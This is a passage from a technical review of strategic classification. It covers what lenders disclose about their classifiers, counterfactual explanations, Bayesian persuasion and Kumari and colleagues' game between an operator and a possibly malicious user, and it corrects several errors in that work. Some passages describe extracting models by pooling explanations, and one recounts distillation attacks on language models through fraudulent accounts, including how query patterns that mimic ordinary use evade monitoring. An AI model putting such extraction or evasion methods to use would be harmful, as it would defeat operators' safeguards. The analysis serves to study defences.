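A partial disclosure can stop working if the lender is slightly wrong about the applicants' prior. In the example with three cut-offs, unqualified applicants aim for 0.1 only if they are more than 60% sure after the disclosure that it is the cut-off. They are 67% sure if their prior gives 0.1 a probability of 20% and 0.5 a probability of 10%. If the probability of 0.5 were 14% instead, they would be only 59% sure, so they would aim for 0.5 and the lender's accuracy would fall back to 1/2.

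Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the lender may not know the prior and that people may have different priors. Applicants may also misjudge how much each feature counts. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi et al., 2024) reports that these mistakes can leave the firm better or worse off than if applicants were fully rational.

Some priors are also hard to believe. In the example with two types, applicants think the lender is equally likely to approve only qualified people or only unqualified people. An applicant who knew her type would probably dismiss *h*₂, and then telling her that the lender uses *h*₁ or *h*₂ would have the same effect as full disclosure.

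Applicants might also learn from the lender's choice of what to publish. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a qualifying score of 0.15 and two equally likely cut-offs, 0.1 and 0.9. If the true cut-off is 0.1, the lender's accuracy is 85% whether it publishes only 0.1 or both. If the true cut-off is 0.9, publishing only 0.9 gives 85% and publishing both gives 75%. (The paper gives 50% for the last figure, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A lender that publishes both cut-offs must therefore be using 0.1, and an applicant who knows the lender's aims can work this out. The main model rules this out by assuming that applicants take the statement literally.

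### What decisions reveal

The game ends after one decision, but real applicants can try again. Suppose the lender in the two-type example has said that it uses either *h*₁ or *h*₂. An unqualified applicant applies without changing her features and is refused. Since *h*₂ would have approved her, she knows that the lender uses *h*₁. If she can reapply for free, she pays 3/4 to acquire the qualified features and gets the loan. Once all the unqualified applicants do this, the lender's accuracy on final applications is back to 2/3.

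The lender would have been safer saying nothing. Being refused would then rule out *h*₂ but leave *h*₁ and *h*₃ equally likely, and a 1/2 chance of approval isn't worth 3/4. She would need one more answer, such as learning that the lender had approved someone with the qualified features. That answer would be enough even without her own refusal, because only *h*₁ approves those features. So the partial disclosure is as accurate as silence in a single round, but it leaves applicants with less to find out.

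The example with three cut-offs has the same weakness. An unqualified applicant who raises her score to 0.1 and is refused can infer that the cut-off is 0.5. She can then raise her score by another 0.4 and be certain of approval.

A reapplication fee could stop people from trying again. In the example with two types, any fee above 1/4 would be enough. But it wouldn't stop an applicant from telling her friends, who haven't applied yet and can get everything right the first time. Applicants can also pool the noisy signals that Avasarala and colleagues study. If the noise differs from person to person, 100 applicants could cut σ to a tenth by averaging their signals.

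An attacker who wants to copy the model can treat a published set as a list of candidates and eliminate them with queries. Suppose the lender reveals only that its cut-off is one of 1,024 evenly spaced values. An honest applicant would still be quite uncertain about the cut-off, but an attacker could find it in ten queries by submitting an application with a score in the middle of the range, discarding the half of the values that the decision rules out, and repeating. Halving the published set saves this attacker only one query, so the disclosure matters much less than whether the lender limits queries.

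A lender could also change its classifier before applicants have worked it out. Cohen and colleagues defend assuming a fixed classifier by arguing that lenders update their models much less often than they make decisions. But infrequent updates also give applicants time to compare results. In the 2024 preprint, they justify the assumption that the prior includes the true classifier by saying that applicants have learned from the classifier's past decisions. If applicants learn this way, further decisions should make them more certain, leaving the lender less uncertainty to exploit.

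Hiding the current classifier can make an operator's decisions worse, even if the classifier changes frequently. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find this in a game with many rounds, where applicants can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, drop the assumption that the classifier is chosen in advance. Their operator learns a classifier together with a set of classifiers to publish, and privately decides which member of the set to use. This gives it more freedom than the lender in the examples above, which could choose only what to say about a fixed rule.

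## Choosing a different explanation for each person

A published set of possible models gives every applicant the same information, but a refusal notice goes to one person, so the lender can tailor it to who she is and how she is likely to respond. Several papers model this choice as the leader's move in a Stackelberg game where the followers are strategic applicants. None of these papers includes losses from attacks in the payoffs.

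### Which counterfactual to name

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, model a lender that sorts applicants into a finite number of profiles. People with profile *x* repay with probability P(*y* = 1 | *x*), and a loan is worth making if this probability is above γ. The lender picks a set *A* of at most *k* profiles that it will approve, and gives each refused applicant one of them as a counterfactual. She knows nothing else about the rule. Approval is worth 1 to her, so if she has no chance with her present profile, she moves to the one in the notice whenever this costs her 1 or less. If π(*x*) is the probability that the lender approves profile *x*, the lender's payoff is

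*u*(π, *A*) = E[π(*x*)(P(*y* = 1 | *x*) − γ)],

averaged over the profiles people have after responding.

Unlike Hardt et al. and Cohen et al., Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that anyone who moves to a new profile becomes as likely to repay as the people already there, so the lender in their model wants people to respond.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and three profiles are equally common (the numbers are invented):

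| Profile | Probability of repaying | Cost of moving to medium | Cost of moving to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | – | – |
| Medium | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Without explanations, the lender approves strong and medium applicants and makes (0.4 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.17 per applicant. If it tells weak applicants that a medium profile would get them a loan, they move to that profile and the lender's payoff rises to 0.2. If it names the strong profile instead, they still move, because moving costs them 0.8 and the loan is worth 1 to them, and the lender's payoff rises to 0.3. But each weak applicant then gains only 0.2 after costs, instead of the 0.7 she would have gained by moving to the medium profile.

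The lender in this model always names the safest profile in *A* that the applicant would be willing to move to. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this by arguing that a bigger improvement is likely to leave her better off in the long run. That may be true of someone who pays off her debts, but the applicant's payoff in the model doesn't include this long-run benefit.

With many profiles and a limit of *k* explanations, finding the best explanations to give is NP-hard. The proof uses the Set Cover problem, which asks whether some *k* sets from a collection together contain every element of a list. Each element becomes a group of refused applicants, and each set becomes a profile that the lender would approve. Moving to a profile doesn't reduce a group's payoff if the group's element is in that set. Any other move reduces it by 2, which is more than approval adds. The lender gets the highest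 possible payoff only if every group can move to one of the *k* explained profiles without this loss, which requires the *k* sets to cover the whole list. A fast method for finding the best explanations would therefore also solve Set Cover quickly, which no known method does.

A simple approximation works well because the payoff is submodular, which means that an extra explanation adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The lender can start with no explanations and keep adding whichever one raises its payoff most. This greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff.

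### Refusing people who would repay

The lender in the example can do even better by refusing medium applicants and telling them, too, about the strong profile. They move to it because doing so costs them only 0.6, and the lender's payoff rises to 0.4. Under the ordinary rule, these applicants would have got a loan without changing, so their gain falls from 1 to 0.4. The model has only one lender, but a second could prevent this by lending to medium applicants as they are.

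For a fixed set of explanations, computing the best policy of this kind takes on the order of *km* comparisons, where *m* is the number of profiles. The lender approves every profile in *A*. It approves any other profile only if its repayment probability is at least γ and *A* contains no safer profile that the applicant could reach at a cost of 1 or less.

Choosing the policy and the explanations together is harder, because an extra explanation can now reduce the payoff. If the lender adds the medium profile to *A*, it has to approve medium applicants, who then have no reason to improve, and its payoff drops from 0.4 back to 0.3. The joint payoff is still submodular, so a randomised version of the greedy method applies. This method picks at random from the *k* most valuable additions at each step and guarantees 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the best payoff.

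Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on records from the lending site LendingClub, with 400 profiles and 20 explanations, and on credit-card data, with 3,200 profiles and 160 explanations. Both methods earned the lender more than giving no explanations, naming the easiest changes or trying to reach as many people as possible. In the credit-card data, cardholders can't erase overdue payments, and most of those who responded hardly improved when the lender optimised only the explanations. Many improved when it also optimised the policy. The study simulated people's responses, and the LendingClub records cover only accepted loans, so the applicants it treated as refused had actually received loans.

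The method can also neglect small groups. With 32 explanations for the credit-card data, it concentrated on people aged 25 to 59 and ignored those over 60. The lender can fix this by giving each age group its own quota of explanations, called a partition matroid constraint. The greedy method then guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff. In the experiment, it also spread the improvement more evenly across age groups.

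All of this depends on the changes actually making people more likely to repay. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues model what happens when some features don't cause repayment in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026). Recommendations that ignore this can encourage gaming, which makes the lender's model less accurate. After the lender retrains it, the old recommendations may no longer work.

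### Explanations that mislead

A counterfactual at least gives the applicant a profile that the lender will approve. Other explanations of a single decision can be accurate and still leave people worse off. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a car insurer whose model predicts a customer's risk as *g*(*x*) = *x*², where *x* is a feature she can reduce. She starts at *x* = 5, so her predicted risk is 25. The insurer explains the prediction with the tangent at that point, *f*(*x*) = 10*x* − 25. Reducing *x* costs her 9 per unit for the first three units and more after that.

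According to the line, reducing *x* from 5 to 2 would lower her prediction by 30 at a cost of 27, which looks like her best choice. The prediction actually falls from 25 to 4, a drop of 21, so she ends up 6 worse off than if she had done nothing. With the full formula, she would have reduced *x* by 0.5 and been 0.25 better off.

Vo and colleagues derive a condition that any such simplified model *f* must meet if it is to be safe whatever the customer's costs. If she starts at *x*₀, then

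*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*) ≤ *g*(*x*₀) − *g*(*x*)

for every *x* that would really lower her prediction. In other words, the explanation must never exaggerate an improvement. This is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't cover an explanation that promises a lower prediction from a change that would raise it.

The lender's attribution of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 shows how hard it is to check this condition from the explanation alone. The attribution understates the benefit of lowering utilisation, which takes 4 off the score rather than 2. If either a short credit history or high utilisation were enough to add the 4, baseline Shapley would still give each feature 2, but lowering utilisation alone would not change the score. An applicant who paid down her cards and waited for her recent inquiries to drop off her file would then expect to take 4.5 off her score, enough for a loan, but she would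 take off only 2.5 and the lender would refuse her again.

Vo and colleagues recommend telling each customer about a specific change and the model's true output after that change. They call this an action recommendation, and counterfactuals are one type. The customer compares the stated benefit with her own cost and follows the recommendation only if it's worthwhile. This can't leave her worse off as long as she knows her costs, she either follows the recommendation or does nothing, and the stated output still applies when she comes back.

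The last condition can fail if places are limited, even when the scoring model stays the same. Suppose a lender lends to the 20 best of 100 applicants and tells ten others how to reach the current cut-off. If all ten reach it exactly, the original 20 still rank above them and none of the ten gets a loan. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes setting targets that anticipate the new cut-off. In the experiments, this made recommendations much more likely to work. Giving people individual targets could raise the success rate further, though it required more effort from them.

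An operator that can only recommend actions loses surprisingly little. If some other explanation would lead a person to a harmless change, the operator can recommend that change directly and get the same response. This works as a general policy only if people with the same features respond in the same way to the same explanation. Three customers who look identical but differ in how hard they find each change might make three different changes after seeing a simplified model, whereas they can only follow a single recommendation or not. Vo and colleagues suggest that an insurer could ask customers about their preferences first.

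They tested the safety claim on 100 simulated people with one feature and a model shaped like a quartic curve. A Taylor expansion, which approximates the model with a curve, led 49% of them to make themselves worse off. LIME, which uses a straight line, led 95% to do so. Action recommendations harmed nobody, even when the operator chose them at random, but the simulation's rule for how people responded guaranteed this result. A straight line also approximates this model badly, so the 95% doesn't indicate how often LIME would mislead real borrowers.

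Another experiment used simulated applicants based on German credit data. Training the recommendations together with the model gave an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for counterfactuals chosen by a fixed formula. Only 84% of applicants followed the jointly trained recommendations, while all followed those chosen by the formula, so the lender didn't need full compliance to make better predictions.

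### Recommending an action without saying what it achieves

An operator can reveal less by recommending an action without giving the result, but the applicant then needs a reason to believe that the action is worthwhile. Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, supply one using Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In this model, a sender publicly commits to a policy for what to disclose before learning the facts, and a receiver considers this policy when deciding how to act.

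Here the fact is the decision rule θ, which the lender doesn't know until it has trained its model. The lender and the applicant start with the same prior over θ. The lender announces how its recommendation σ will depend on θ, trains the model and then makes the recommendation. The applicant updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If *u*(*a*, θ) is her payoff from action *a*, she has reason to follow every recommendation if

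E[*u*(*a*, θ) | σ = *a*] ≥ E[*u*(*a*′, θ) | σ = *a*]

for every action *a* that the lender might recommend and every alternative *a*′.

In their example, the lender wants an applicant to pay off debt, whether or not she then gets the loan, so its payoff is 1 if she pays and 0 if she doesn't. There are three possibilities: she will get the loan only if she pays, she will get it anyway, or she won't get it even if she pays. Suppose the first has a probability of 0.3, paying costs her 1, and getting the loan is worth 2 more to her than a refusal. If she has no information, paying gains her 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average, less than the cost of 1, so she doesn't pay.

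The lender can announce that it will always recommend paying when payment would make the difference, and will also recommend it with probability *q* when it wouldn't. After such a recommendation, the probability that payment matters is

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*q*).

She follows the recommendation if this probability is at least 1/2, so the lender can set *q* as high as 3/7. At that value, she pays with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, although half of these payments don't affect the decision.

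| | Lender's payoff | Applicant's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 |
| Best recommendations | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rule published | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harris and colleagues point out that persuasion never leaves either side worse off on average, but for the applicant this is true only in comparison with having no information. If the lender published the rule, she would pay only when it helped, and would gain 0.3. Under persuasion, she may pay far more often than it helps. If paying cost her 0.1 and made a difference with probability 0.0475, the lender could get her to pay 95% of the time.

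The lender also has to keep its promise after training the model. At that point it would prefer to recommend paying every time, but applicants who suspected this would go back to ignoring its recommendations. An applicant with one refusal notice cannot check whether the lender is keeping its promise.

When there are many features, finding the best policy exactly can take exponential time, but Harris and colleagues give a polynomial-time approximation. They also ran simulations using four features from data on 9,282 customers with home-equity credit, with invented actions and costs. The best recommendations never did worse for the lender than publishing the rule or saying nothing. The theory guarantees this because the lender can always recommend whatever people would have done in either case. The advantage was larger when applicants were less certain about the rule.

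### What each approach reveals and who gains

| | What the person receives | Must it be true? | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez | One profile that the lender will approve | Yes | Gains by following, but may pay more than necessary |
| Vo and colleagues | A change and the model's output after it | Yes | Can't lose by following |
| Harris and colleagues | A recommended action | It has to be good advice only on average | No worse off on average than with no information |

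The operator gains in all three, because it chooses among the responses that people would be willing to make. It still has a lot of choice when its explanations must be true. For example, the action recommendations that Vo and colleagues call safe would include telling a weak applicant about the strong profile but not the medium one.

Individual explanations also let the operator see people's features both before and after they adapt, provided it waits for each person to apply before explaining anything. If it publishes its rule instead, it sees only the adapted features. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, use both sets of features to estimate how hard it is for different people to change their features, and so how they would respond to a rule the operator hasn't tried. Their method gives each person at least two recommendations.

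### When people pool their explanations

Suppose a competitor invents several hundred loan applicants so that it can combine the answers they receive into a copy of the lender's model. These applicants have no real debts to pay off, so the costs that determine people's responses in the three models don't restrain the competitor. None of the three papers computes an equilibrium against such an attacker. Harris and colleagues say that someone with access to several people's recommendations may be able to reconstruct the model, but they leave the problem to future work. Both papers by Vo and colleagues assume that people deal with the operator independently.

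Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez come closest, because they limit the lender to *k* explanations partly to stop an adversary from reverse-engineering the policy by impersonating different people. The limit applies to the whole population, so opening more accounts doesn't get around it. But each application also produces a decision, so if there are 400 profiles, an attacker who can invent applicants freely can map the policy in 400 applications without using any explanations. If the lender approves everyone above a certain repayment probability, and the attacker knows how the profiles rank, nine applications are enough.

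The choice of explanation can reveal how the lender ranks profiles by risk, which the decisions don't show. The lender names the safest profile within the applicant's reach. If an attacker knows from other notices that a profile easier to reach was also in *A*, it can infer that the lender considers that profile riskier. With enough notices, the attacker could start to reconstruct this ranking, which is probably more valuable than the lender's list of approved profiles.

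Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested a milder kind of sharing. With some probability, each simulated applicant saw a second explanation chosen at random from *A* and followed whichever suited them better. The lender kept a large advantage even when leaks were common. These strategic applicants were looking for an easier route to a loan, and the test, like the price of opacity, didn't count any loss from a competitor copying the model.

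Action recommendations give an attacker more information because each one includes a true output of the model. A customer who receives a quote and one recommendation learns the output at two points. If the model is linear, an attacker gets two equations per query and needs about half as many queries as with quotes alone. The operator can't easily remove this information, because the accuracy of the stated output protects honest customers from harmful changes. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives how the error of a copied model depends on the number of counterfactuals collected.

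Pooling recommendations can undo persuasion even without an attacker. In the debt example, suppose the lender makes a separate random draw for each applicant, and two applicants with the same profile share their recommendations before acting. If either was not advised to pay, both know that paying is pointless. If both were advised to pay, the probability that paying matters rises from 50% to 70%. They therefore pay with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)² = 0.43 instead of 0.6. If five applicants share their recommendations, the probability that they pay falls to 0.31, barely more than if the lender had published the rule.

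The lender could draw one recommendation for each profile and give it to everyone with that profile. But people with different scores face the same cut-off, so they could still learn about it from each other. Under the best policy, where *q* = 3/7, the applicant is exactly indifferent about paying, so even weak evidence that paying wouldn't help would change her mind. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who gradually learns how a receiver uses outside information that the sender can't see. It assumes that the source of this information stays fixed, whereas a pool of shared recommendations keeps growing.

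Attackers already pool answers from language models on a large scale, although not explanations of decisions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying its models' capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of under 700 per account. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), an operator can catch careless campaigns of this kind, but not ones whose queries follow the same statistical pattern as ordinary use.

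An operator that can't tell which users are working together could assume that they all are. *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (2026) takes this approach to datasets, with an attacker who may obtain everything released so far. A lender using the greedy method could do the same by adding explanations only while the benefit of each one exceeds the extra harm such an attacker could do with it. This stopping rule would suit the benefit, which shrinks with each new explanation, but the harm can rise in jumps. DualCF, for example, needs only two counterfactuals to copy a linear model, so the second could do the lender far more harm than the first.

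## Repeated queries from a user whose intentions are unknown

An operator that can't tell which accounts belong together can still watch how each one behaves over time. Kumari and colleagues model this as a game in which a possibly hostile user asks for many explanations and the operator can only guess the user's intentions. This makes their game closer to the lender's original problem than the models of strategic applicants are.

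The game has several versions. In the 2022 preprint, Kumari and colleagues reduced each explanation to a single number for its "relevance". Kumari's doctoral dissertation, *When and How to Protect?* (2022), replaced relevance with the variance of the attribution and treated the game as one case of a wider problem. In another case of that problem, a phone's operating system decides whether to share motion-sensor data with an app that may be spying on the phone's owner. Kumari and colleagues also used the variance in the 2024 version, which Springer published as a book chapter in 2025.

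### Who chooses what

At the start, the user is randomly assigned to be honest or malicious. The user knows which, and the operator starts with a probability π₀ that the user is honest. The user then sends a series of queries, and for each one the operator returns a decision and a feature attribution with some noise added.

The malicious user is preparing a membership inference attack and uses the explanations to work out the variance below which a record counts as a member. The attacker chooses only when to stop imitating an honest customer and attack, possibly at random, while the operator chooses only when to block the user.

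A fixed rule, not the operator, sets how much noise to add, and it adds less the more the operator believes that the user is honest. An operator can therefore use the game to decide when to stop explaining, but not how much to explain until then.

Kumari and colleagues assume that more noise lowers an attribution's variance, down to zero for a user who is certainly malicious. But adding independent noise to each of the *n* numbers in an attribution raises the sum of squared deviations by an average of *n* − 1 times the variance of the noise. For the refused applicant's attribution of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, that sum is 0.69, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would raise it to about 3.69 on average. To lower the variance, the operator would have to move the four numbers closer together.

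### A game about prices

The structure comes from economics. Kumari and colleagues cite *Strategic Pricing in Volatile Markets*, a 2019 working paper by Gryglewicz and Kolb on limit pricing, where an established firm keeps its prices low to persuade a potential competitor that entering the market would be unprofitable. The competitor doesn't know whether the firm has low costs or is only pretending to. It can enter at any time but can't reverse the decision, and demand fluctuates randomly.

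| | Limit pricing | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Player with a private type | Established firm with low or high costs | Honest or malicious user |
| Imitating the better type | Keeping prices low | Sending ordinary queries |
| Giving up the imitation | Raising prices | Attacking |
| The other player's final move | Entering the market | Blocking the user |
| What fluctuates | Demand | Variance of the explanations |

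The analogy with the pricing game is weak in two ways. First, neither firm controls demand, whereas the user's queries largely determine the variance. Second, the firms act at opposite extremes of demand. The competitor enters when demand is high, and the high-cost firm is tempted to raise its prices when demand is low, because entry is then unlikely to happen soon. *Feedback strategies in the markets with uncertainties* (2024) uses the same pair of cut-offs. In the explanation game, attacking and blocking both happen when the variance is high, so each player tries to act before the other.

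Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, fully solve a simpler game of this family. In each period, an agent who is either strong or weak sees the current stakes and decides whether to stay or quit for good. A strong agent always stays. A weak agent's payoff from staying rises with the stakes and with her reputation, which is the market's belief that she is strong. She stays when the stakes are high and quits when they are very low. In between, she randomises with odds that make staying as good as quitting.

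In one of their numerical examples, a weak agent with a reputation of 32% stays for certain as long as the stakes are at least 0.4. If they drop to 0.3, she quits with a probability of about one half. Suppose she stays. By Bayes' rule, her reputation rises to

0.32/(0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5) = 0.48.

With this better reputation, she is certain to stay unless the stakes fall below 0.3. The market learns something from her staying because it knows how likely a weak agent was to quit. Similarly, an operator can learn from a user's patience only if it knows how likely a malicious user would have been to attack by now.

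### The variance as a random process

Kumari and colleagues model the variance of successive explanations, *X*, as a geometric Brownian motion, the standard textbook model of a share price:

d*X* = μ*X* d*t* + σ*X* d*W*.

*X* grows at an average rate μ, and random shocks of relative size σ push it up or down. *X* never becomes negative, and its future depends only on its current value. The attacker expects it to rise towards a threshold.

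Geometric Brownian motion suits a quantity that neither player controls, but an attacker can affect the variance of the explanations by choosing queries. Repeating a query returns the same attribution, apart from the noise, and sending an input near the decision boundary can raise the variance. Kumari and colleagues assume that the attacker's best queries produce a geometric Brownian motion. They don't derive those queries, so the attacker in their game decides when to attack but can't influence what the explanations contain.

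They estimate μ and σ from each dataset's test records, then simulate 100 further stages starting from the variance of the last test record. But test records have no natural order, so shuffling them would change the starting point. They also don't report whether the sequence behaves like a geometric Brownian motion, which would be easy to check. Successive changes in log *X* are independent in such a process, but have a correlation of −0.5 if the records are in random order, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one.

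In one experiment with ten artificial features, the estimated σ was so large that the simulated variances fell to zero and the game did not develop. A geometric Brownian motion tends to zero whenever σ²/2 is greater than μ. The result therefore follows from the assumed process and doesn't show that a model with ten features is safe to explain.

### What the operator believes

As long as the user hasn't attacked, the operator updates its belief with a formula that Kumari and colleagues call Bayes' rule:

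π = 1/(1 + (1 − π₀)*R*).

*R* should be the probability that a malicious user would have gone on behaving like an honest one. An honest user does so with probability 1, so the correct rule is

π = π₀/(π₀ + (1 − π₀)*R*).

The printed formula omits the prior π₀ from the numerator and the first term of the denominator. Since (1 − π₀)*R* can't exceed 1, the belief cannot fall below 1/2 unless the operator catches the user attacking.

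| Prior belief that the user is honest | *R* | Printed formula | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The error hardly matters for users the operator already trusts, but it is very large for a suspicious user. With a prior of 0.1, Bayes' rule would need 21 observations like the one in the first row to raise the belief above 1/2, while the printed formula needs only one. Because the noise depends on the belief, the operator would immediately start giving this user much clearer explanations.

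The way Kumari and colleagues calculate *R* is also a problem. They take it from the probability distribution of the Brownian motion, as a measure of how close the variance has come to the threshold. In the pricing and reputation games, this probability comes from the weak type's strategy, and without it the operator can't know how much evidence a user's good behaviour provides. The payoff equations also hold the belief constant while the attacker imitates an honest user, although the simulations update it at every stage.

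### What each player gains

The payoffs below are rates per unit of the current variance, except for the operator's loss from an attack, which is a lump sum. The operator's payoff from serving a user is *s*.

| | Before any attack | After a successful attack | After the operator blocks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | *P* | *M* + *d*′ | −*k* |
| Honest user | *P* | *P* | *P* |
| Operator, if the user is malicious | *s* | −*d*′ | *k* |
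| Operator, if the user is honest | *s* | *s* | *s* |

*M* is what the attacker gains from the information in the explanations, and *d*′ is the further benefit of a successful attack. Attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount *d*. Kumari and colleagues assume that *k* is greater than *s*.

According to the last column, an honest user whom the operator blocks still gets *P*, and the operator still gets *s*, the payoff for serving that user. Blocking an honest user therefore lowers neither payoff. This removes the trade-off that the game is supposed to be about, because the operator has no reason to find out who is honest. Only a fixed detection cost *c*, which appears in the equations but not in the table, keeps it from blocking everyone immediately.

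The assumption that *k* is greater than *s* also implies, strangely, that at the same level of variance the operator earns more from an attacker it has blocked than from an honest customer it is serving. A lender with these payoffs would want to attract thieves, provided it could catch them. In reality, blocking a thief saves the lender at most the loss the thief would have caused.

### When to stop

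Both players face what mathematicians call a stopping problem: whether to carry on for now or take a final step. Let *F*(*x*) be the value to a player of carrying on when the variance is *x*, *r* the discount rate, and ψ*x* the current payoff. While nobody acts, *F* satisfies

*rF* = μ*xF*′ + ½σ²*x*²*F*″ + ψ*x*.

The left side is the return a player would require on an asset worth *F*. The right side is what carrying on actually yields, which is the expected growth in value plus the current payoff. The solutions have the form

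*F* = *A*₁*x*^β₁ + *A*₂*x*^β₂ + ψ*x*/(*r* − μ),

where β₁ > 1 and β₂ < 0 are the roots of ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − *r* = 0. The last term is the value of carrying on forever, and the other two are the value of being able to stop.

Two conditions determine the cut-off at which a player stops. The value of waiting has to equal the payoff from stopping, and the two must also have the same slope there, since otherwise the player would do better to stop slightly earlier or later. For a user who is certainly malicious, Kumari and colleagues find that the operator should block when the variance reaches

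*u* = [β₁/(β₁ − 1)] × [*c*(*r* − μ)/(*k* − *s*)].

The second factor is the variance at which blocking breaks even. The first is greater than 1 because blocking is irreversible and the variance may still fall. Suppose, with invented values, that *r* is 5%, μ is 2%, σ is 20%, *k* is 10, *s* is 5 and *c* is 100. Blocking then breaks even at a variance of 0.6. But β₁ is 1.58, which makes the first factor 2.72, so the operator should wait until the variance reaches 1.63.

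This calculation is sound for the payoffs given, and economists use the same one to decide when a firm should make an irreversible investment. But Kumari and colleagues also use *u* as the attacker's threshold for membership inference, so that a record counts as a member if its variance is below *u*. The formula for *u* includes only the operator's costs and rewards, the discount rate and the movement of the variance, not how members differ from non-members. If the operator's detection cost doubled, *u* would double, and the attacker would class more records as members even though neither the model nor its training data had changed.

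The attacker's cut-off is less definite. The proof replaces the two conditions with inequalities and derives a lower bound for it, although the stated result is that an upper bound exists.

### The two cut-offs and the theorem

The solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium. This is an equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state, here the variance and the operator's belief, and is a best response from every state onwards. It consists of two curves:

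- The operator blocks the user once the variance reaches *U*(π).
- The malicious user imitates an honest one while the variance is below *L*(π), and at or above *L*(π) randomises between carrying on and attacking.

*L* rises with π, the operator's estimate of how likely the user is to be honest, because a trusted user gets less noise and can aim higher. *U* falls as π rises, so the operator blocks a user it trusts at a lower variance than one it suspects. Kumari and colleagues argue that a user with a high variance is less likely to be honest, even when π is large. But an estimate of honesty should already take the variance into account. The 2022 preprint first describes *U* as increasing and later gives conditions for it to be non-increasing.

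*U* falls because the operator's belief enters the formula only through the ratio of *L* to *U*, and one of the conditions used to derive the formula makes the right to block worthless when the variance is at *L*. The closer *L* is to *U*, the less the operator gains by waiting. With the invented numbers above, *U* falls from 1.63 when *L* is negligible to 0.6, the break-even point, when the two are almost equal. The formula does not include any trade-off between the chance of catching an attacker and the chance of blocking a customer.

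To find *L*, Kumari and colleagues place it between a curve *L*⁺, for explanations with the least noise, and a curve *L*⁻, for those with the most. Their main theorem states that there is a unique equilibrium where these curves meet, if and only if a certain inequality holds. Let λ be the attacker's payoff from stopping and λ′ its rate of increase with the variance. Write ς for *L*⁺/*L*⁻ and

*e* = λ − *PL*⁺/(*r* − μ), *g* = *L*⁺(λ′ − *P*/(*r* − μ)).

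Here *e* is what the attacker gains at *L*⁺ by stopping instead of imitating an honest user forever, and *g* measures how quickly this gain grows. The theorem requires that

β₂(*g* − β₁*e*)/ς^(β₂ + 1) ≥ β₁(β₂*e* − *g*)/ς^(β₁ + 1).

The theorem would be hard to use in practice, because an operator would have to calculate the curves in the inequality before it could tell whether the theorem applied.

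The payoff that Kumari and colleagues choose for the 2024 experiments causes a deeper problem:

λ = *x*(0.8 log(2π) + π)/*b*,

where *b* is a constant that they set separately for each explanation method. This payoff is proportional to the variance *x*, and so is the payoff from imitating an honest user forever. Doubling the variance doubles both, so if attacking is better at one variance it is better at all of them, and there is no cut-off to find. In the equation for the attacker's curve, *L* = λ(*L*, π)(*r* − μ)/*P*, the *L* cancels out. In the theorem, *e* and *g* are both zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. It holds, but every ratio ς then solves the underlying equation, so the solution isn't unique.

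Kumari and colleagues leave the fixed cost of attacking, *d*, out of this formula, although they include it in their description of the payoffs. Including it would give the attacker a definite cut-off, because an attack would then be worthwhile only if there were enough to gain.

Even a unique crossing point wouldn't complete the proof, because the attacker is supposed to randomise above *L* and the paper never calculates the probabilities. Without them, we can't tell whether the attacker is indifferent between attacking and waiting, or whether the operator's beliefs are consistent with the attacker's behaviour.

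### What the simulations found

In the 2022 preprint, Kumari and colleagues estimated the process from explanations of the MobileNet image classifier's outputs for 500 flower images, and simulated the game for four attribution methods. The operator blocked the attacker in time with three of them, but the attacker succeeded with Gradient\*Input, which multiplies each feature by the gradient.

This doesn't show that Gradient\*Input is more dangerous, because the researchers set the payoffs by hand and used different ones for each method. The attack succeeded with Gradient\*Input, which had the lowest fixed cost to the attacker (*d* = 4.62) and the highest benefit (*d*′ = 30). For the other three methods, the cost was between 13 and 35 and the benefit between about 7.6 and 20.

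The 2024 experiments used five datasets that are common in membership-inference research: the shopping records (Purchase), hospital records (Texas) and census data (Adult) mentioned earlier, and the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The baseline explanation method was Gradient\*Input. The others were Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, and LRP and Guided Backpropagation, which pass a network's output back through its layers.

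| | Gradient\*Input | The other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Above 50% | 100% |
| Texas | Above 50% | 100% |
| Adult | Above 50% | Above 50% only for LRP |
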